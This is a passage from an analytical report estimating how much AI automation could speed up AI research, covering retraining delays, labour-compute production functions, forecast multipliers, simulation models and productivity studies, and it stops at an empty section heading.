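Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely because the loops that take seconds improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Those loops should run out of improvements unless the slower ones also run. He suggests that progress might accelerate while AI takes over the work, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and then level off. He notes that even without acceleration, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

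Whether progress could run away therefore depends on how far and how fast the generation time can fall, as well as on r.

### Retraining each new model

Training a new model from scratch is the clearest example of a long generation time. In a March 2025 Forethought note on retraining, Tom Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, including about three months of training. If a 15-month gap consists of 12 months of research followed by three of training, making research ten times faster cuts the gap to 4.2 months, of which training takes up 71%. A laboratory would also need to shorten the training run to reduce the gap much further.

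A laboratory can shorten a training run by accepting a less able model than it could otherwise train. If better methods halve the compute needed to train a given model, the laboratory can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Halving the time requires training to split across the available chips as efficiently as before.

Davidson estimates that software must double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to halve the length of the training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it delays the fastest explosions proportionally the most.

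His simple simulations give much longer delays. They start with full automation of AI research and show how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite:

| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

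The 20% estimate assumes that laboratories shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the work. In the simulations, full automation arrives while runs are still long, and half the compute goes to retraining, which slows research whether or not anyone has to wait. Part of the two- to threefold delay therefore comes from having less compute for research.

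Davidson calls this a rough note. His simulations continuously update one model instead of training each new model from scratch, so they allow infinite progress that a minimum time per model generation would rule out. But they leave out improvements that don't need retraining, such as cheaper inference and better tools, which could speed up research while the next model trains.

### Logging what projects wait for

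Nobody has published figures on how much of an AI project's time is spent waiting. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software to record how researchers divide their time among activities such as writing code, analysing results and checking the work of AI systems. They expect AI to make such tracking easier, but warn that it could invade employees' privacy and miss thinking done away from a screen.

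Their categories do not include waiting. Because the software would follow people rather than projects, a project could sit idle for a week while its researchers recorded full days of work on something else. A laboratory would learn more from a log that recorded what each project was waiting for at every moment. An invented project of 100 days shows how it could use one:

| What is holding up the project | Days now | Days with AI researchers 50 times as fast |
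|---|---|---|
| Coding, planning and analysis | 40 | 0.8 |
| Waiting for a colleague to start or review work | 15 | 0.3 |
| Waiting for free chips | 10 | 10 |
| Experiments and training runs | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting for human approval | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The project becomes 2.2 times as fast. A log of working hours would have recorded only the first 40 days, and all the work in those days becomes 50 times faster.

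The log should count only activities that delay the finish. If coding continues during a training run, the overlapping days count toward whichever ends later. The log should also record the size of each experiment and whether a smaller or shorter one would have led to the same decision. This would help settle the disagreement between Researchers 3 and 5.

Ord wants frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training models from scratch and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Those figures would show how quickly an improvement reaches the next AI researcher. Repeating the project logs as agents take over more work would show whether the waits are shrinking too. The waits could also grow, since researchers who propose 50 times as many experiments may lengthen the queue for chips.

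## Can the separate gains be multiplied together?

Suppose an AI company replaces its staff with 50 times as many AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast. Each is also as able as the best person, which makes them another four times as productive. Multiplying the three gains gives 10,000 times as much effective research labour, but in the calculation below, progress would speed up by only roughly five to 25 times.

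### Using the same chips twice

Running more copies and running them faster both require the same chips. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 10 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, that uses a fifth of its computing power to run AI researchers. It could run 10 million at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. If it previously had 4,000 human researchers, it could have 2,500 times as many at the same speed or 50 times as many at 50 times the speed, but not 2,500 times as many at 50 times the speed.

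With a parallelisation exponent of 0.3, the 200,000 fast researchers raise effective labour 162-fold (50 × 50^0.3), while 10 million slow ones raise it only tenfold. Greenblatt and Lifland ignore the efficiency lost by running each copy faster, so the fast researchers' real advantage would be smaller.

Making researchers abler can also use chips that the other gains need. A model may do better research if it reasons for longer, but then each researcher uses more compute and takes longer to finish. Greenblatt and Lifland think the company might therefore start with fewer, slower researchers and reach 200,000 fast ones once each needed less compute.

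Some gains are also easy to count twice. The estimated 50-fold gain from speed already includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so counting nights and weekends separately would wrongly triple the total. Cheap labour and extra copies overlap too, because the low price lets the company afford the copies.

People tend to arrive at a larger overall speed-up when they estimate gains one at a time than when they estimate the total directly. When asked for the total, the five researchers in Forethought's interviews expected AI progress to become about five times as fast on average. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the same researchers' estimates for separate improvements, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was 14 times.

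### From 10,000 to 25 or less

The parallelisation penalty applies to the number of copies but not to their speed or ability. With an exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many researchers provide 50^0.3, or 3.2, times as much labour. Multiplying this by 50 for speed and four for ability gives about 650 times as much labour.

The company still has the same chips for experiments. The production function used earlier combines labour and experiment compute, here with equal weights. At ρ = −0.2, 650^(−0.2) is 0.27, the average of 1 and 0.27 is 0.64, and 0.64^(−5) is about 9.5, so research goes about 9.5 times as fast.

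| ρ | Progress multiplier | Time to make ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 months |
| −0.2 | 9.5 | 2.1 years |
| −0.4 | 4.7 | 3.7 years |

The last column uses the time-saved formula with the same illustrative growth figures as before. The largest multiplier is more than five times the smallest, but the time saved ranges only from 6.3 to 9.1 years, because even the smallest removes most of the wait.

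Delays that neither labour nor chips can shorten reduce the multipliers further. If human approval takes 5% of a project's time, for example, the three multipliers fall to 11, 6.7 and 4.0 under Amdahl's law.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

The next table starts from the middle case, with ρ = −0.2 and a multiplier of 9.5, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the middle case | Range tried | Progress multiplier |
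|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies, relative to human staff | 50 | 5 to 5,000 | 8.1 to 12 |
| Parallelisation exponent | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 8.7 to 13 |
| Ability | 4 | 2.1 to 33 | 8.2 to 14 |
| Speed | 50 | 6.5 to 250 | 5.7 to 13 |
| ρ | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 | 4.7 to 25 |
| Weight of labour | 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 4.0 to 27 |

The range for copies goes up to 5,000 because Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers is thousands of times the staff of a leading company. The range for ability comes from the log-normal table in the section on the best researchers. The lowest speed is the earlier estimate for systems in autumn 2026. The highest speed allows for specialised chips, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think could run a small number of copies five times as fast as ordinary chips.

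A thousandfold difference in the number of copies changes the result by only about half. The two inputs that describe how labour and compute work together, ρ and the weight of labour, matter much more. The weight has received less attention than ρ but matters just as much. If a laboratory divides its research budget sensibly, the weight equals labour's share of that budget before the gain. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI implied a weight of about a third. At that weight, even unlimited labour could speed up research only 7.6 times, compared with 32 times if labour and compute had equal weights.

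This ranking depends on compute being a serious constraint. If ρ is −0.4, varying speed over the same range moves the multiplier only from 3.8 to 5.1. If ρ is 0, it moves the multiplier from 9 to 57, so speed would matter a great deal to the laboratory.

### Three imagined companies

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the total without a formula, by comparing three companies that can use the same total amount of computing.

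| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | A normal mixture | Everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI takes over its research. Its staff think 50 times as fast, so they do 50 years of work in a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects automation to speed up progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of about 20.

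The workforce grows fivefold in one step and 50-fold in the other. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the two increases as worth about the same because large teams are harder to use well. They apply an exponent of 0.7 to the smaller increase and 0.3 to the larger one (5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2).

AutomatedCorp has the same number of copies, speed and parallelisation penalty as the worked case. If its better researchers are also worth a factor of four, Greenblatt's guess of 20 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.05, and his lower figure of ten to about −0.19. Both values of ρ are within the range Davidson considers likely.

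Greenblatt explains why the two steps should be similar by imagining aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. If they wondered what automation would do for them, they would be imagining something close to our own situation. They might wrongly suspect that faster researchers would add little. He argues that we should expect about as much from the next step as from the last, unless we have a particular reason to think that returns diminish just beyond our own level.

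He and Lifland concede several ways in which the steps could differ:

- People lose time starting work and switching between tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Giving SlowCorp two weeks would allow for this.
- The best researchers may matter far more than the rest. SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to a level that a few people had already reached.
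- NormalCorp may already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much does not grow much more.
- Researchers with enough time might eventually work out the best possible experiments in advance, after which more thinking would add nothing.

The farmer's problem is the most serious of these. In the production function with equal weights, the two steps are the same size only if ρ is 0. If SlowCorp has about 1/650 of NormalCorp's effective labour, NormalCorp would match its results in two weeks at ρ = 0 and in less than three days at ρ = −0.4. Someone who expects compute to limit AutomatedCorp can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless, because a lower ρ both makes SlowCorp do worse and reduces AutomatedCorp's gain.

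Greenblatt doubts that today's companies are at such a special point. He points to the history of compute growth discussed earlier, and notes that companies can't pay to make their employees faster or much better. They may have balanced the number of employees against the number of chips, but they have never been able to do the same with speed, which is a good reason to distrust equal weights for speed. But Davidson's reply about Bob, the lone slow researcher, also applies to the aliens, who would have little use for more chips, unlike real companies.

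### The multipliers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a progress multiplier to each of four stages in their forecast for AI 2027. The multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than without it. They also estimate how long people alone would need to get from each stage to the next.

| Stage | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years for people alone to reach the next stage |
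|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best AI researcher, but faster and cheaply | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

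Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast, but research only five times as fast. Much of the gain comes from using chips differently. At present, a company that gave its most important team all its chips instead of a fifth of them would make that team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could use the chips continuously and might go five times as fast. They estimate that this flexibility would make the company's research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. They also include smaller factors for running smaller experiments, wasting less compute and testing more in each experiment, and reduce the total slightly for blind spots. The result is 5.8, which they round down to five.

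The same method gives 417 for the superhuman researcher, a figure they reject as too high. They multiply the coder's factor of five by new factors for flexibility, smaller experiments and more elaborate experiments, although the five already includes some of each. They also include separate factors for the better research taste that comes from having more researchers and from having more capable ones.

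Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer two other methods, which give 26 and 24. One starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would cut their pace to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% gives a net speed-up of about seven. They then multiplied by three for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for greater ability, and roughly halved the result because the copies think alike.

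The other method starts with the average fivefold speed-up from Forethought's interviews. It doubles that figure because compute supplies about half of AI progress, so software progress must speed up by more than AI progress as a whole. It then multiplies the result by the same 2.5 for ability.

The agreement between the two methods, which give 24 and 26, is weaker evidence than it seems, though Kokotajlo and Lifland find it surprising. Both methods depend on the 2.5 from their survey of eight people, and only the one that gives 26 includes the penalty for copies that think alike. Applying that penalty to the other method would reduce 24 to about 12. If they had kept the poll's 60%, the 26 would have been about 50.

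The multiplier for the superintelligent researcher comes from the same survey. Replacing median researchers with the best was worth a factor of 3.25 in research taste, and this stage is two such steps higher. Since 3.25 × 3.25 is about ten, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If each step were worth only a factor of two, it would rise to 100. The final 2,000 is a further extrapolation, reduced to allow for diminishing returns.

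To get dates, they estimate how long people alone would take, then simulate how quickly AI would do the same work, with the multiplier rising from one stage to the next. They suppose that ten years of research produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more produce one as good as the best, which increases total research by half. They also assume that equal proportional increases in total research produce equal proportional gains in ability. Two more steps of the same size therefore require the total to grow by half, and then by half again, from 15 years to about 34. People alone would need 19 years for this, and in the simulation AI takes about four months. If the step from median to best had taken ten years instead of five, people alone would need 60 years instead of 19.

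They answer the objection from Amdahl's law by pointing again to research taste, arguing that choosing better experiments can speed up progress even if AI can't make the experiments run faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced this forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which includes compute for experiments and allows it to grow. Its median forecast is slower. If research taste were the only thing that improved after full automation, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, whereas in the old forecast each took about a third less time than the last. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings still get faster.

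### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates what happens after the initial speed-up. It uses the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast, but holds the company's compute fixed and assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

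Their own formula gives an initial speed-up of 15 for software progress. They assume equal weights and ρ = 0, so thinking 30 times as fast is worth 30^0.5, or 5.5. The extra copies are worth only 2.8, because they are also subject to a parallelisation exponent of 0.6. Forethought's interviews imply 10 if one uses the researchers' overall estimates, or 28 if one multiplies their separate ones. The AI 2027 poll about having less compute implies 21.

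Davidson and Houlden choose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They go below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements. A modest shortage of compute would justify a similar reduction, since their formula gives 7.5 if ρ is −0.2.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on r, defined here for increases in labour with compute held fixed. The estimate starts from the value of 1.4 for computer vision and rises to 4 after upward adjustments like those in Forethought's earlier estimate. It then falls to 1.7, partly because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to design for, and to 1.2 because software improvements will probably get harder to find. This median of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold of 1, after much larger adjustments in both directions, and the full range is 0.4 to 3.6.

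The last main parameter is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They start from the same comparison as Greenblatt and Lifland, with 10^28 operations to train an AI researcher and about 10^24 for a human lifetime. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people. They multiply this by another 10^4 to 10^10 for learning more efficiently than people. A human brain, for instance, sees very little data for its size and spends only part of its time on anything relevant to AI research. The combined improvement is between 10^6 and 10^16, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

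The simulation repeats one simple step. Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of:

2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much progress speeds up when parallel labour is added, and its median is 0.3. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to 11 days. With r = 1.2, the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. It would take 14% less with r = 3.6 and 37% more with r = 0.4. The model also lowers r slightly after every doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit.

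Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance of making it within a year | Chance of making it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The yearly chances round to 60% and 20%. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Compute provided half of the progress in that period, but the model holds compute fixed, so matching that progress takes six years' worth of software progress.

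Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time that everything afterwards takes, so an explosion that lasts one year with a speed-up of 32 would last 16 years with a speed-up of 2. Fitting ten years of progress into one also requires that software's limits be distant and that r stay high until software is close to them, which is why Davidson and Houlden consider it unlikely.

### Do the formulas make guesses look like evidence?

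One critic objected that the paper's equations and simulations give its guesses too much authority, because many people would read only the headline figures and assume that evidence supported them. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that better learning algorithms could improve on the brain's by a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly rule those out. Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up comes from asking five people.

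Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially weak and that the true uncertainty was wider than the simulation allowed. He removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecast and added more warnings. But he defended using a model. It has only four lines of code, and most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. He argued that without the simulation the forecast would have been worse, because he would have understood less well what his guesses implied, and that other people would have found it harder to try different guesses.

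He then tried a different limit himself, letting software surpass human learning by a factor of up to 10^16 instead of 10^10. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. Criticism of the limits therefore weakens the forecast of an extreme explosion much more than the forecast of a moderate one. The test doesn't show that the moderate forecast would withstand an error in the initial speed-up, which changes the length of every step.

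More detailed models have the same problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) is easier than the last. METR suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question, and that even rough measurements of uplift, the extra research output people get from using AI, would narrow the range much further.

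## How much faster has AI already made AI research?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much AI has sped up AI research as a whole. Researchers have measured how quickly people finish tasks and how much code they produce, and AI companies have released their own estimates. The gains are large for single tasks but smaller for finished work. An AI tool might write a program in a tenth of the time, but its user still has to decide what to build and check the result, and the lab still needs chips to test it. AI progress also depends on larger training runs, which faster programming does little to speed up.

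### From a task to a person's output

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where a successful machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. People give AI the tasks that suit it, so the speed-up on those tasks can be far greater than the speed-up over a whole working week.

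A randomised experiment avoids this problem because users don't choose whether to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated programming tasks. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers did real tasks on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

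The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure no longer applies. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence is self-reported. In a 2026 METR survey, for example, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. People who have just received a better model may also overestimate their gain, because they think of the tasks that used to fill their day, which the model now does quickly, and overlook the tasks that have replaced them.

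### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to the company's shared code.

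The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed over those months, so he and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% of the gain came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use.

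Even 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, and someone having a productive month will also generate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of just 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

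The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study did not measure whether the extra code was worth having.

Checking the code became harder because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

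The company was a favourable place to look for gains because it paid for the tools and didn't limit their use. He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for the industry. An AI laboratory might do better still, since its staff know the models well and much of its code is new. Adoption at the software company raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

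### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed output further, from lines of code to finished releases. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

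| Measure of output | Multiple of its level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI appears to have transformed software development when progress is measured in lines of code, but the improvement in releases is only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which is a ρ of −3 in the notation used for labour and compute. If the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited AI output would raise the output of the next stage by only 26%.

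A count of releases can understate progress, because a developer may put more into each one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet.

An AI laboratory doesn't have to find customers before it can use a better training method, so the last loss matters less for research. The earlier losses probably carry over. The laboratory's equivalent of a release is an improvement that makes it into the next model, and someone first has to choose the idea, test it and decide whether to trust the result.

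### Giving agents the whole project

If agents could do all of that themselves, human effort would no longer limit them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is being given data that no longer resemble what it was designed for.

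Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, almost without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

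The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

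Before the trial, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on technical problems they could not solve. The agents did not get stuck on the engineering, but their papers failed for lack of creativity and judgement, as most of the group had predicted.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the failures were not limited to one system. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these, rather than on improving a known score.

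That distinction could explain why the same kind of agent did so well in the August contest against 28 human researchers, where every method received a score. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging. An agent that can do the engineering frees some of a researcher's time, but the researcher still has to judge whether a project is worth continuing.

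### What the laboratories report

AI companies have better data on their own research than outsiders do, and have begun to release some of it. The companies produced all the figures below themselves.

| Company's figure | Reported value | Why it may differ from the research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Much of the code may be routine or easy to write |
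| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | AI may use more lines for the same job |
| Staff estimates of the gain from Claude Mythos Preview | About four times | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | A share of work is not a rate of progress |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI | 100 times as large after six months | It measures what goes in, not what comes out |

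The eightfold increase in code resembles a result from Demirer and colleagues, who found that agents working alongside developers multiplied lines of code by 8.4, while releases rose by 20%. Anthropic's code had at least passed the company's checks, so the increase is probably a somewhat better sign of useful work. It is still weak evidence of how many research questions the company answered.

The automation index is meant to measure research work rather than code. Chan and colleagues describe it as the proportion of research and development that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which put the proportion at 26%. Suppose that figure is right, all work is equally valuable, and people do as much as before. Total output is then 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what people produce. The true gain could be higher because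 AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if AI has taken over the least valuable work.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase over six months, which it announced in July 2026, sounds the most dramatic, but we can't tell from it how much research AI was doing. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff comes closest to measuring effective research labour. The production function from the section on cheap labour can be used to estimate how much this speeds up research. If labour and compute substitute moderately well (ρ = 0) and labour has a weight between a third and a half, four times the labour makes research on algorithms 1.6 to 2 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of AI progress and growing compute supplies the other half, AI progress as a whole becomes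 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

Those figures assume that what the staff reported is accurate. If the true gain in labour were 1.46, as at the software company, AI progress would be only 7% to 10% faster, which would be very hard to see in the record.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

These calculations treat AI's help as a single step. Better algorithms also produce better AI, which helps with the next round of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether this feedback is now strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. It measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and puts the condition as a product of three terms:

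(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The last term is about 6.5, so gaining one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. The first term is the r of earlier sections, here for all research inputs together. The paper sets it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With r = 1, research effort must grow by 15% to keep up the pace as algorithms become 15% more efficient. So if a model that is one point better raises research productivity by less than 15%, progress will slow unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

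The paper estimates from reported gains among engineers that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. AI therefore supplies roughly three fifths of the extra effort needed. The paper concludes that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising.

A feedback loop below the threshold still amplifies one-off gains. With r = 1 and no feedback, doubling research effort would eventually make algorithms twice as good as they would otherwise have been. At 9% per point, the feedback would make them about five times as good, provided the other inputs kept growing.

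The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the next table shows what the paper's formula gives for each, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| First stage of training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 18% |
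| First stage of training, the paper's choice | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

The feedback is nearly five times too weak under the slowest estimate, but a gain of 9% would already be enough under the fastest. Both results use the same figure for how much AI helps engineers, so a better survey of engineers would not resolve the difference between them.

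The 9% comes from reports about individuals, so it can miss the extra work that one person's gain creates for others, as it did for He and colleagues' reviewers. The paper also gives a second way to calculate the number, using the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Older studies suggest that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Multiplying this increase by AI's share of the research budget gives the gain in total research effort.

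If that share were 10%, each point would add only 1.5% to 3%. The share would have to be between 30% and 60% for each point to add 9%. No laboratory has published its share, and the 15% to 30% range comes from studies of different tasks and generations of models, so this calculation can't replace the first. But 9% may be too high if laboratories still spend most of their research money on people and experiments.

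The feedback may also be uneven, because AI helps most with algorithms that it can test with little compute, such as code for running models more efficiently. If two necessary processes each use half of a laboratory's compute and AI improves only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total improvement to a factor of two. Such an acceleration would look impressive for a while and then stall.

### How others read the evidence

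Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, draw a slightly stronger conclusion. They write that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are likely approaching it, and they expect the gap to keep narrowing.

The paper's authors give this view weight as a judgement, especially since some work at the companies concerned. It adds little evidence, because the paper cites only *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for this claim. Two of the people who made that estimate give a more cautious account in a METR research note (2026). They call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, because none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming.

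Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that AI is speeding up the company's work, but says of fully autonomous self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

Most experts at the 2025 workshop expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, a rise in the automation index from 1% to 26% fits both views. The first camp can extrapolate the trend to 100%, while the second can reply that AI automated the easiest quarter of the work first.

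### Why partial help reveals little about full replacement

The figures so far describe people who use AI. The large gains discussed in earlier sections would come from AI replacing those people, so today's data are only weak evidence of how large those gains would be.

One reason, discussed in the section on cheap labour, is that ρ matters much less for small increases in labour than for large ones. The next table compares a fourfold gain, like the one Anthropic's staff reported, with the 650-fold gain at the imagined company in the previous section. Both cases give labour and compute equal weights.

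| ρ | Research speed-up from 4 times the labour | From 650 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

To tell these cases apart today, a laboratory would have to distinguish a 2.0-fold speed-up from a 1.8-fold one. After full replacement, the same difference in ρ would mean a 25-fold speed-up rather than a 5-fold one.

Some of the gains are also small while people still do part of the work. An agent that thinks 50 times as fast as its user spends most of its time waiting if the user has to approve each step. Copies of an excellent researcher can't raise everyone's judgement if they only write code. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the overall speedup, until AI can do that work too.

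Demirer and colleagues' low elasticity describes how poorly additional AI-written code substitutes for human review and other human work. If AI took over the review as well, this elasticity would no longer limit the result. The software company had already moved much of its reviewing to AI, without an obvious drop in quality.

But the present data could also make full replacement look easier than it is, because people hand over the work that AI does well and that they can check quickly. The remaining work may be much harder, as the two rejected papers suggest, so the automated share could rise steadily and then slow before it reaches the last tenth of the work. Evidence from partial use is therefore a better guide to how close AI is to replacing researchers than to what would happen afterwards.

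### Measuring a whole laboratory

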